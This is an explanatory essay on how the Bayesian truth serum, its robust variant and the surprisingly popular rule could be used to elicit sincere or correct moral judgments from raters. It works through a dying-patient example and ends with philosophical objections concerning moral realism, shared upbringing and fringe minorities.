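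As with the zero-sum version of peer prediction, however, raters would lose nothing by all answering "not wrong" without reading. The team can fix this by reducing α, the weight on the prediction score. With α at one half, sincere raters average +0.042 in the running example, while unanimous raters still get zero. Kong and Schoenebeck show that whenever the information score has the larger weight, no other equilibrium pays the group more in total than sincerity does. The scores then no longer add up to zero, so the team must cover the difference.

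Even with α at 1, a rater who skips the case while the others read it can expect a total of at most −0.14, compared with an average of zero for those who read. She gets this by answering "not wrong" and predicting 30% for "wrong". Under the 2005 peer prediction method, the gap was only 0.026. If reading takes 20 cents' worth of her time, the team needs a multiplier of about 1.5 to make it worthwhile, compared with 7.7 before.

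### What the raters have to believe

In the running example, a rater expects to earn more by answering "wrong" only if she gives the 50% state a probability above 62%. Raters who judge the lie wrong give it 83% and the others give it 36%, so every rater expects to earn more by answering truthfully. Each of the serum's assumptions helps to ensure this.

The raters need a common prior, although the team doesn't have to know what it is. Suppose one rater initially thought the 50% state was only 20% likely, but knew that everyone else considered the two states equally likely. She reads the case and judges the lie wrong, which raises her probability for the 50% state to 56%. That is below 62%, so she expects to earn more by answering "not wrong". She expects this because she thinks other people overestimate how many would condemn the lie. Such beliefs are surely not rare on moral questions, because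 people disagree both about the questions and about how strict or lax the public is.

The raters must also be interchangeable, meaning that once the state of opinion is fixed, their signals are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose the group includes a few members of a religious order who condemn every lie, whatever other people think. A member learns nothing about general opinion from her own verdict, so she still gives the 50% state a probability of one half. She expects to score −0.26 for answering "wrong" and −0.03 for answering "not wrong", so she does better by hiding a view she holds with complete conviction. If the team ran the serum separately within the order, everyone would answer "wrong" and predict that everyone else would too. They would all score zero, which would at least remove the penalty for sincerity.

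As in peer prediction, the method depends on raters with different views making different forecasts. If a well-known poll has already led everyone to the same forecast, both answers score zero.

Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, also lists the assumption that respondents want only a high score. This seems doubtful for moral questions, where people may care how their answers make them look. A rater who judges the lie wrong gains 0.39 points by answering sincerely. If she would give up a dollar to keep her view off the record, each point must be worth more than about $2.50 to her for sincerity to be the better choice.

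### Small groups

The theorem assumes infinitely many raters. It also holds for a large enough finite group, but how large depends on the prior, which the team doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, complain that other authors have discussed the serum without mentioning this limitation. In their example with three raters, a sincere rater expects a total score of −0.45 but would expect +0.30 if she gave the opposite answer. With the same prior and a very large group, she would expect +0.19 for answering sincerely and −0.24 for lying.

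Three raters are too few in the dying-patient case as well. The version of the serum for finite groups compares a rater with each of the others in turn. For each comparison, it sets aside both raters' reports and calculates the shares and the average prediction from the rest, adding one imaginary vote for each answer so that no share is zero. With three raters, that leaves one real answer and two imaginary votes. If the remaining rater answered "wrong", the share of "wrong" is two thirds, and she predicted 43%. If she answered "not wrong", the share is one third, and she predicted 24%. In both cases "wrong" is more common than predicted, so even a rater who judges the lie not wrong scores higher by answering "wrong". In this example, sincerity is an equilibrium only in groups of at least eight.

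Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum works with any group of three or more if there are only two possible answers. It collects the same two reports but scores them with the quadratic scoring rule. A forecast y of an event's probability scores 2y − y² if the event happens and 1 − y² if it doesn't. A rater who believes the probability is p but announces y has an expected loss of (p − y)², so if she has to choose between two forecasts, she prefers the one closer to her belief, which is not always true under the logarithmic rule.

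To score a rater's answer, the team takes a second rater's prediction y for "wrong". It raises the prediction by δ if the first rater answered "wrong" and lowers it by δ if she answered "not wrong", where δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y. It then scores the adjusted prediction against a third rater's answer. The team also gives the first rater's own prediction a separate quadratic score against the third rater's answer.

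Suppose the first rater judges the lie wrong, and the second rater predicted a 24% chance that the third will answer "wrong". If the first rater answers "wrong", the forecast moves to 49%, and if she answers "not wrong", it moves to zero. From the 24% prediction, she could infer that the second rater judged the lie not wrong. She would then put the chance at 39%, which is closer to 49% than to zero. If the second rater predicted 43%, the forecast would move to either 87% or zero, and the first rater's belief would be 48%, which is again closer to the higher figure. Witkowski and Parkes prove that, under their assumptions, an honest answer always leaves the forecast closer to the first rater's real belief than the opposite answer would. This is because the second rater's prediction always lies between the two beliefs that the first rater could hold after learning the second rater's view.

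| Rater's own view | Expected score for a sincere answer | Expected score for the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Not wrong | 0.76 | 0.70 |

With the prediction score included, a rater's total is always between 0 and 2, so no rater owes the team money. The team can also score raters in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers immediately, whereas with the original serum it has to keep all answers secret until the end.

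The robust version still needs a common prior, and it can reward raters more for all giving the same answer than for being sincere. If everyone answers "not wrong" and predicts 0% for "wrong", each rater gets the maximum score of 2, while sincere raters in the running example average about 1.53. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest setting a fixed total budget, leaving out one rater at random, paying the others according to their scores, and giving the remainder to the rater left out. The raters don't know in advance who that will be. The sincere equilibrium then pays raters at least as much as any other.

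In separate work, Witkowski and Parkes drop the assumption that raters share a common prior by asking each rater for a prediction both before and after she receives her signal. They note that the method does not work for opinion polls, because people arrive with their opinions already formed. A team therefore could not use it to ask whether abortion is wrong, but could use it for an unfamiliar moral case, where the rater can make a prediction from a short description before she reads the details.

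### A truthful answer can be mistaken

"Truthful" in Prelec's theorem means sincere, and a sincere answer can still be incorrect. Prelec's 2019 slides contrast questions whose true answer depends on the person, such as whether she would vote for a proposition, with questions that have the same true answer for everyone, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A sincere answer about one's own vote is usually correct, but many people sincerely and wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital. The serum scores answers to both kinds of question with the same formula. Moral verdicts resemble answers to the voting question if they only express the rater's own attitudes. If there are moral facts, they resemble answers to the Philadelphia question, and raters can be sincere but wrong.

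Prelec also proved that when α is 1 and everyone is sincere, a rater's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual state of opinion, plus a constant shared by all raters. In the 50% state, raters who judge the lie wrong score 0.85 more than the others, because they gave that state a probability of 83% and the others gave it 36%. Prelec adds that if the distribution of opinion is enough to determine a single objectively true answer, the scores rank people by the probability they gave to that answer. The surprisingly popular rule builds on this idea to choose an answer for the whole group.

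Suppose, though, that lying to the dying patient really is wrong but only 10% of raters think so. Those who judged the case correctly then score −1.21, and the others score +0.13. The dissenters were right to expect that answering sincerely would be rewarded, but they were unlucky that so few people agreed with them.

A rater's prediction estimates how common an answer will be, not how confident the rater is in their own moral judgment. A rater who is certain that the lie is wrong and one who is barely persuaded may both answer that it is wrong and predict that 43% of raters will say so. The serum does not measure how sure either of them is, and averaging their predictions would not give the probability that the lie is wrong.

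The team has to word the second question carefully, because the payments depend on it. Suppose all the raters misread it and enter 95% for whichever answer they gave, meaning that they are 95% sure of it. A rater who judges the lie not wrong would then expect an information score of 0.45 for saying so and 0.55 for answering "wrong". Raters who judge it wrong would also do better by answering "wrong", so all the raters would be paid more for giving the same answer.

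## How the surprisingly popular rule picks an answer

The Bayesian truth serum pays raters, but it doesn't settle which answer the team should accept when they disagree. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed using the same two reports to choose an answer. Under their surprisingly popular rule, the team accepts the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The rule includes no payments. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that it also assumes people don't answer strategically, and builds on it to design a method for voters who might.

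With two possible answers, the team needs to make only one comparison, which Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, write out as a formula. If x is the share of raters who answer "wrong" and m is the average share that all the raters predicted for it, the team accepts

"wrong" if x > m, and "not wrong" if x < m

Unlike the serum, which uses a geometric mean, the rule takes the arithmetic mean of people's predictions. The mean predictions for the two answers therefore add up to 100%, so exactly one answer gets a larger share of the votes than predicted, unless both shares equal their predictions.

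### Philadelphia and Columbia

Most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because they know only that it is a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. In the survey results that Prelec presented in 2019, 67% answered yes to Philadelphia, while the average prediction was that 77% would. The rule selects "no" because it was more popular than predicted, at 33% against 23%. The rule can also select the majority answer. Asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, 64% answered yes against a prediction of 59%, so the rule selects "yes".

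People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who knew better expected to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues explain the result by treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin, which might land on "yes" 90% of the time if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% of the time if it were not. People know both percentages but not which one applies, so their predictions fall somewhere between the two. The actual figure is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is more common than predicted and wins, even though most people would say "yes" in either case.

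Giving extra weight to confident people, a more familiar remedy, would not have helped with Philadelphia, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can reliably find the correct answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct idealised versions of the two questions in which the votes and confidence are identical but the correct answers differ.

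| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Share who would answer yes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would answer yes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Mean prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Answer selected | No | Yes |

The team sees only the votes, the confidence and the predictions. The votes and confidence are the same for both questions, so the team needs the predictions to see that the 67% vote for "yes" is lower than respondents predicted on Philadelphia and higher than they predicted on Columbia.

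### What the theorem assumes

In the model behind the rule, each possible state of the world is a possible correct answer. People know how opinions would be distributed in each state but not which state is actual. Each person votes for an answer if she thinks it is probable enough. The other assumptions are the same as for the truth serum: a common prior, interchangeable raters and an infinitely large group.

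For two answers, the theorem is that people on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everyone votes for it. The proof starts from the fact that a vote for an answer is evidence for it, because people vote for what they have reason to believe. By Bayes' rule, the answer must then get a larger share of the vote if it is correct than if it is incorrect. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares. Unless she is certain of the truth, she gives some weight to the lower share, so her prediction for the correct answer is too low, and therefore so is the mean prediction.

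People are unlikely to know exactly how opinion would divide if Philadelphia were the capital, but the rule can still work if they simplify. If they predict the vote only for the possibility they think more likely, the rule selects the same answer. People who find the prediction too hard and enter 50% move the result towards majority opinion. If everyone enters 50%, the rule becomes a majority vote.

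With three or more answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Luo and Liu select the one that beats its prediction by the largest margin. Prelec and colleagues' theorem for this case uses a different quantity, which they call the prediction-normalised vote. For answer k it is

V(k) = xₖ × Σ (yₖᵢ ÷ yᵢₖ)

where xₖ is the share of people who voted for k, yₖᵢ is the share that those people predicted for answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. The sum recovers the prior from the predictions. In the dying-patient case, the sum for "wrong" is 1 + 0.567 ÷ 0.243 ≈ 3.33, which is 1 divided by the 30% that raters expected before they read the case. The normalised vote is therefore an answer's actual share divided by the share people would have expected at the outset.

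The answer with the highest normalised vote is correct if each answer has its own signal and the people who vote for an answer always give it a higher probability than other people do. The second condition fails if, for example, one group gives answer A a 40% chance and votes for it, while another group gives A 45% and B 55% and votes for B. If A is correct, the second group was closer to the truth, and the method could select B.

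### Selecting a verdict on the lie

In the dying-patient case, the mean prediction for "wrong" lies between the two sides' forecasts of 43% and 24%, depending on how many raters each side has.

| State of opinion | Share who judge the lie wrong | Mean prediction | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% judge the lie wrong | 50% | 34% | Wrong |
| 10% judge the lie wrong | 10% | 26% | Not wrong |

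A majority vote would be tied in the first state. The surprisingly popular rule would be tied at 30%, because if 30% of raters judged the lie wrong, the mean prediction would also be 30%. The rule in effect replaces the majority vote's threshold of one half with the share that raters expected beforehand. The team doesn't need to know this share, because it is implicit in the predictions.

The votes and predictions identify the state of opinion. To call the selected answer correct, the team must also assume that the 50% state occurs only if the lie is wrong and the 10% state only if it isn't. The equivalent assumption is easy to accept for Philadelphia, because if it were the capital, more people would have learned so at school and would say yes. But a moral view can become common for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Suppose a popular television drama showing a patient harmed by a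 doctor's lie has just moved opinion from the 10% state to the 50% state. The votes and predictions would be the same whatever had caused the 50% state, so the rule would still select "wrong", but the team would have detected only the drama's effect on opinion.

Prelec's 2019 slides apply this approach to a survey of about 2,000 philosophers on 30 disputed theses. They give an "odds ratio on Truth" of 2.56 for objectivists against subjectivists and 1.29 for non-physicalists against physicalists. Nobody can check these figures, and they are meaningful only if philosophers' opinions would have been distributed differently had the other side been right.

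Raters who care about the verdict could also manipulate it. In the 50% state, suppose some of the raters who judge the lie not wrong predict that everyone will answer "wrong". If they make up a little over a fifth of all raters, the mean predicted share of "wrong" answers rises above 50% and the rule selects "not wrong". They could do this while reporting their own views truthfully. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging such manipulation by paying raters with the Bayesian truth serum, which would give these predictions a very low score.

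### Tests on questions with known answers

The 2017 paper tested the rule on four kinds of question.

| Questions | People who answered |
|---|---|
| Whether a named city is the state capital (50 states) | 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 members of the MIT community, in separate surveys |
| General knowledge, true or false (80) | 39 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market |
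| Whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant (80) | 25 dermatologists |
| Whether an artwork's market price is above $30,000 (90) | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, in separate surveys |

Across all the studies, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals and 14% for general knowledge questions. In the studies where Prelec and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, although that difference could be due to chance.

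The gain on general knowledge was probably small because people had little idea how others would answer. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of those questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, so the rule could seldom overturn the majority.

The art study shows a different kind of majority error. Most people know that expensive artworks are rare, so they guess low when they see an unfamiliar one. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%, much as it lowers the threshold to 30% in the dying-patient case. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* also uses predictions about other people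 to handle errors from shared information, and it can estimate each person's expertise if they answer several questions.

These error reductions are impressive, but the majority was often wrong on these questions, which left the rule many errors to correct. In the state-capital surveys, respondents judged whether each state's largest city was its capital, which is true in only 17 of the 50 states. Prelec and colleagues used pilot surveys to help choose the 80 general knowledge questions, and the majority in those pilots was wrong on 39 of them. Two of the state-capital surveys also paid bonuses for correct answers, which a team collecting moral labels couldn't do.

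Later data on factual questions still favour the rule. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) used answers from 89 people about the 50 state capitals. The majority was wrong on 24 of them and the rule on seven. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020), 459 people each judged 100 school science statements from a pool of 500. Majority voting got 114 statements wrong and the surprisingly popular rule got 81 wrong. On the easiest fifth of the statements, the rule made four errors and the majority made three. On statements for grades 6 to 8, the rule cut the errors from 29 to 15.

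### Tests on future events

The rule has done less well at forecasting. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied it to a full season of American football, using an average of 18 people a week who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported that it beat the majority, with 174 correct predictions out of 256. Their corrigendum fixed a coding error and reduced this to 170, slightly below the majority's 172.5 (ties count as half).

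In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further tests, registered their plans in advance, and used quizzes to measure what people knew about the subject.

| Events | Group | Majority correct | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% |
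| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | Top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule came out ahead in every group with demonstrated knowledge, but never by more than about three percentage points, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Such tests may be too small to settle the matter. When Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, the rule had a statistically significant advantage in only 39% of them, even though it was the better method by construction.

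### A minority that knows it is one

The difference between the two sets of results makes sense if the rule depends on an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake. Someone who has heard of Harrisburg knows the answer and can guess that most people don't, but nobody has comparable knowledge of next Sunday's football. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Stefan Herzog, a decision researcher who was not involved in the 2017 study, says the genius of the approach is that a more knowledgeable minority can "reveal itself" by predicting that most people will disagree.

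Rutchick and colleagues illustrate this with the question whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. It is to the west, although most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose 30% of people know this and predict that 15% will say "west", while the other 70% predict 10%. The mean prediction is 11.5%, well below the actual 30%, so the rule picks "west". But the rule can fail if the minority who are right don't know they are a minority. If they thought the fact was common knowledge and predicted that 80% would say "west", the mean would be 31%, just above the actual 30%, and the rule would pick "east".

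A minority can also know that it is a minority and be wrong. Suppose 10% of people believe that the moon landings were faked, and they predict that 15% will say so because they realise that most people disagree. If everyone else predicts 3%, the mean prediction is about 4%, so the rule selects "faked". The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the majority knows how many believers there would be if the landings were real. In practice, people may badly underestimate how common a fringe belief is. Something similar happened in the football data, when 22% of the self-rated experts picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers. The mean prediction was 20%, so the rule selected the Browns, but the Steelers won.

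For a moral question, the team would have to decide which kind of minority it was dealing with. People who opposed slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it surely knew they were outnumbered, but most cranks know this about themselves too. A group may also have no informed minority, as when all the language models in it have learned the same mistake.

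## What these methods could find when the question is moral

The surprisingly popular rule corrected a mistaken majority about Philadelphia, and it might seem able to correct one about right and wrong. The argument that it could, illustrated here with the dying patient, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a fact about whether the lie is wrong, and people's judgments respond to it.
2. Raters share a prior. They start with the same odds that the lie is wrong and the same beliefs about how opinion would divide in either case.
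3. Given the fact, raters make their mistakes independently of one another.
4. More people would judge the lie wrong if it were wrong than if it were not.
5. Therefore, in a large enough group, the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than raters predicted is correct.

The conclusion follows from Prelec and colleagues' theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the argument's four premises. All four are doubtful, though the argument still holds with weaker versions of some of them.

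### Evidence or values

For these methods to find a moral fact, people's judgments need to respond to it only slightly. If 31% of people would condemn a lie when it is wrong and 29% when it is not, a threshold of 30% still separates the two cases. The group would have to be very large, because even with 2,100 raters the typical sampling error is one percentage point, enough to reach the threshold. Anything else that moved opinion by two points, such as a television drama, would also hide the effect.

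A bigger worry is that the model assumes raters disagree only because they have different evidence. If they learned the vote, they would all work out which state they were in and agree on the verdict. In the 50% state, half the raters judge the lie not wrong, and the model implies that all of them would change their minds on learning that the other half disagree. Some people surely would, but two nurses can agree about what the patient wants and how he would take the news, and still disagree about lying to him because one cares more about honesty and the other more about comfort. Learning the vote gives neither nurse much reason to change her priorities.

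A defender can reply that caring about honesty is a kind of evidence. If people have some ability to notice what matters, then one nurse's belief that honesty is important gives the other a reason, perhaps a weak one, to take it more seriously. This position is reasonable, and a vote can be a signal of a moral fact only if it works this way. The defender can also say that many apparent disagreements about values are about facts, such as whether patients who learn they are dying become more distressed. That is probably true, but in those cases the team could ask the factual question directly and perhaps check the answer.

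A label also doesn't include the rater's reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares human and model verdicts on items from an ethics benchmark and distinguishes label agreement (the same final judgment) from rationale alignment (similar stated reasons). One rater may condemn the lie because the patient has a right to know, and another because the family might sue. The rule counts both votes equally, although the second rater may not have considered the morality of the lie.

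### What the raters have to share

When a question has only two possible answers, the rule doesn't need raters to share a common prior, which they seem very unlikely to do on moral questions. A follower of Kant, who thought lying was always wrong, and a utilitarian, who looks only at the effects on people's welfare, won't start with the same odds that a lie is wrong. But suppose both accept that 50% of raters would condemn the lie if it were wrong and 10% if it were not. The Kantian is 95% sure that it is wrong, so he predicts that 48% will condemn it. The utilitarian puts the chance at 20% and predicts 18%. Whatever odds people start with, their predictions fall between 10% and 50%, so the average does too, and comparing it with the actual share gives the right answer.

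So raters can disagree about morality as long as they agree about how opinion depends on it. It is odd to expect agreement on that, and if raters are mistaken about it, the rule can select the wrong answer. Suppose the lie is wrong and 50% of raters say so, but all of them overestimate how many people would recognize this. They believe that 90% would condemn the lie if it were wrong and 40% would if it were not. If they think the two possibilities are equally likely, they predict that 65% will condemn it. Because only 50% do, the rule selects "not wrong".

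The independence premise fails whenever people who grew up in the same church or the same decade make the same moral mistakes. For example, suppose the moral fact changes the share of people who condemn the lie by 20 percentage points, while a strict or lax upbringing, shared by all the raters, changes it by 40.

| | Strict upbringing | Lax upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| The lie is wrong | 70% condemn it | 30% condemn it |
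| The lie is not wrong | 50% condemn it | 10% condemn it |

Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the raters don't know which kind of upbringing they have had. Beforehand, they expect 40% to condemn the lie, so 40% is the rule's threshold. The rule gives the right answer when 70% or 10% condemn the lie and the wrong answer when 30% or 50% do. It is therefore right only half the time, and adding more raters doesn't help.

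If the raters all know that their upbringing was lax, they expect either 30% or 10%, so the threshold falls to 20% and the rule gives the right answer in both cases. Shared upbringing therefore does no harm if people allow for it in their predictions, but the assumptions that everyone around us shares are usually the hardest to notice. The rule would also give the right answer in all four cases, even with nobody knowing about the upbringing, if the moral fact accounted for 40 points and upbringing for 20.

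In this example, raters' mistakes can be correlated, as long as the moral fact affects opinion more than any influence the raters fail to account for. That is hard to believe about questions that have long divided people by religion and generation. Language models have a similar problem because they learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

### If the moral truth could not have been different

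Many philosophers think basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise. Philadelphia could have been the capital of Pennsylvania, but if torturing people for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible situation. It then seems to make no sense to ask how people would vote if such torture were fine, and the fourth premise depends on questions like this.

An example from arithmetic suggests a solution. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, but it is 7 × 13 and could not have been prime. Someone who doesn't know this can still sensibly think that a vote for "prime" is more likely if 91 is prime than if it isn't, because if it isn't, some people will have found the factors. On this epistemic reading, the alternatives are possibilities that the rater can't rule out, whether or not they could really have been true. That is enough for the theorem, which uses only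 the raters' probabilities. The rule might well do better than a majority vote on 91, because people who know the factors also know that the number looks prime.

The epistemic reading deals with necessity, but a rater still has to estimate how much opinion would differ depending on whether a moral claim is true or false. With prime numbers, anyone can measure this difference by testing how often people call prime numbers prime and how often they call other numbers prime. Moral questions have no answer key, so the rater has to rely on her own views about how well people recognise moral truths. She will expect a large difference if she thinks they recognise them clearly, and none if she thinks moral opinion comes entirely from upbringing. The team could try to estimate the difference from cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as cruelty for fun, but these reveal little about opinion on hard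 questions.

Even if every premise holds, Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule selects the best answer given the evidence people have. If that evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer may be wrong. They suggest making this explicit in the question, for example by asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence". The moral version would ask whether the lie is more likely wrong than not, given the arguments and experience people now have, but a society that had heard only bad arguments could still get the wrong answer.

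### What a correct answer would be

The argument also changes with what one thinks a moral verdict is. Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 62% of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. Realists can take the argument as it stands, but they have the most trouble with its first premise, because the more independent the facts are of what people think, the harder it is to explain why people's opinions would follow them.

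A constructivist thinks that moral truth is whatever people would agree on in suitable conditions, for example if they were well informed, impartial and had thought the matter through. On this view, present opinion probably has some connection to the truth. To test the rule, the team could ask some raters to discuss the case at length and see whether they moved towards the surprisingly popular answer. If raters usually did, a constructivist would have decent evidence that the rule works. A realist could dismiss the result, because people can persuade each other of something false.

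For a relativist, a verdict is correct only by the standards of some group. Armstrong (2017), in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, suggests that the rule would in practice reduce "is killing wrong?" to whether killing is wrong by widely shared moral criteria. A minority could still be right about that, as when a society says that everyone has rights and dissenters point out that it has left some people out. But the team has to choose the group first, because raters from two societies with different standards would be answering different questions. If the team wanted only the prevailing norm, it could more simply pay raters to match each other.

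An expressivist thinks that calling the lie wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. On this view, votes are more like preferences. *Collective Revelation* notes that the Bayesian truth serum can produce truthful answers even about whether someone prefers red or white wine. The serum could reward honest disapproval in the same way, but there would be no fact for the surprisingly popular rule to identify. If more people prefer white wine than predicted, it doesn't follow that white wine is better.

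*Moral Bayesianism* tested whether degrees of moral judgment obey finite additivity, the rule that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. In this respect, moral judgments were more like beliefs than desires, which is some psychological evidence against a simple version of expressivism. The result also supports treating moral judgments as signals, but it doesn't show that moral facts exist, because people can have beliefs about things that don't exist.

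Some philosophers argue that if people believe morality is objective, that is some reason to think it is. Pölzler and colleagues call this the "presumptive argument". The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) addresses whether ordinary people do believe morality is objective. The answer has practical importance for the team because if some raters think they are reporting a fact and others think they are expressing a feeling, their votes don't measure the same thing.

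### Slavery and a cruel fringe

Opponents of slavery are an example of a moral minority that was right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of people in a poll condemned slavery and predicted, on average, that 40% would agree with them. The result depends on what the other 80% predicted.

| Predicted by the 80% who accept slavery | Mean prediction | Actual share who condemn it | Answer selected |
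|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16% | 20% | Wrong |
| 20% | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24% | 20% | Not wrong |

The rule's result can change for reasons unrelated to whether slavery is wrong. Condemnation wins if people who accept slavery put the share of opponents below 15%, and approval wins if they put it above 15%. In the second row, they predict this share correctly, and condemnation loses only because the abolitionists overestimate it. If the abolitionists had predicted 15% instead of 40%, the mean prediction would have been 19% and condemnation would have won. A petition campaign that told everyone the true number of opponents would have brought all the predictions to 20% and produced a tie.

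The same rule would also select a cruel view under similar conditions. Suppose 20% of people think that members of some despised group deserve no protection from violence, and they predict that 40% will agree. If everyone else predicts 10%, the mean prediction is again 16%. This is below the actual 20%, so the rule selects their view, just as it selected "faked" for the moon landings.

Prelec accepts that minorities can be badly wrong. In Scientific American he says the rule suits situations with a "hierarchy of knowledge", in which people who know more can often tell what the others don't know. Abolitionists may have been in that position. They had grown up with the usual defences of slavery, whereas many of its defenders had probably never listened to someone who had escaped it. But members of a cruel fringe can also say that they know the mainstream view well and that the mainstream has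 never read their pamphlets. The votes and predictions could be identical in the two cases, so the team would have to examine each group's reasons to tell them apart.

A poll of citizens would also have left out the people who were enslaved, and they knew the most about slavery. Suppose they made up a third of the population and all condemned it. Including them would have raised the share condemning slavery from 20% to 47%. Choosing whom to ask is partly a moral decision, and the team has to make it before using any of these methods.

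### The nearest attempts

No published study appears to use the surprisingly popular rule to decide whether something is morally wrong. Prelec and colleagues propose it for panels on scientific or artistic merit and for legal and historical disputes. The research group's MIT web page, *bayesian truth serum*, lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Surprising Popularity*, mentions the morality of abortion as a possible topic. He adds that the method works only if learning the truth is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. On abortion, it would surely be easier for people to coordinate by following their religion or political party.

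The nearest thing to a direct use, apart from the odds that Prelec's slides gave for philosophers' theses, is another of Hanson's posts, *Majoritarian Philosophy*, which draws on a 2009 survey that asked philosophers 30 questions. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports that 931 members of leading departments answered the survey and that 216 from that group also predicted the results. Hanson was tempted by moral anti-realism, but he found that realism was the most popular view among all respondents, leading professors and specialists, and that it was also surprisingly popular. He concluded that he should seriously consider changing his mind.

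Realism is a view about moral questions and doesn't answer any of them. The rule works just as well on a moral question from the same survey, which asked whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. The figures below leave out answers such as "it depends".

| View | Mean prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley | 70.5% | 89.9% |
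| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Moral judgments express beliefs | 60.1% | 79.5% |

The rule selects all three views because they were more popular than predicted, but each was also the majority view. Their selection is weak evidence for them, because Bourget and Chalmers found that respondents underestimated support for the majority view on 19 of the 30 questions. If philosophers tend to think their colleagues are more evenly divided than they are, the majority view will be more popular than predicted on most topics, and the rule will add little to a majority vote.

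### Paying for honesty alone

The case for using these methods on moral questions is much stronger if the team wants only sincere labels. The Bayesian truth serum scores beliefs and attitudes by the same formula, whether or not they are true. Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, proposes the serum for surveys about philosophical cases and calls the answers "subjective". He means only that experts have reached no consensus to score the answers against, and he takes no position on the nature of the concepts.

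The slavery example shows how much the two aims differ. An abolitionist predicts that 40% of people will condemn slavery. If she assumes her prediction is accurate and knows what the other side predicts, she can calculate her information score for each answer.

| Predicted by the 80% who accept slavery | Her expected score for "wrong" | Her expected score for "not wrong" | Answer selected by the surprisingly popular rule |
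|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.83 | −0.24 | Wrong |
| 20% | +0.42 | −0.17 | Not wrong |

The verdict differs between the two rows, but in both she expects to do better by answering honestly. People who accept slavery also expect to do better by saying so. In either case, the team would learn that 20% of people condemn slavery. If it had paid for matching answers instead, it might have recorded no dissent.

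A record of dissent is useful even if nobody can yet tell which dissenters are right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to a project that trained a model on crowdsourced moral judgments, argues that the average judgment often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". It cites the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of LGBTQ+ people as changes that needed disagreement. Honest minority labels would at least preserve the disagreement for later readers to assess. They would also help anyone who still hopes to find moral truth in the data, since hidden views can't serve as evidence.

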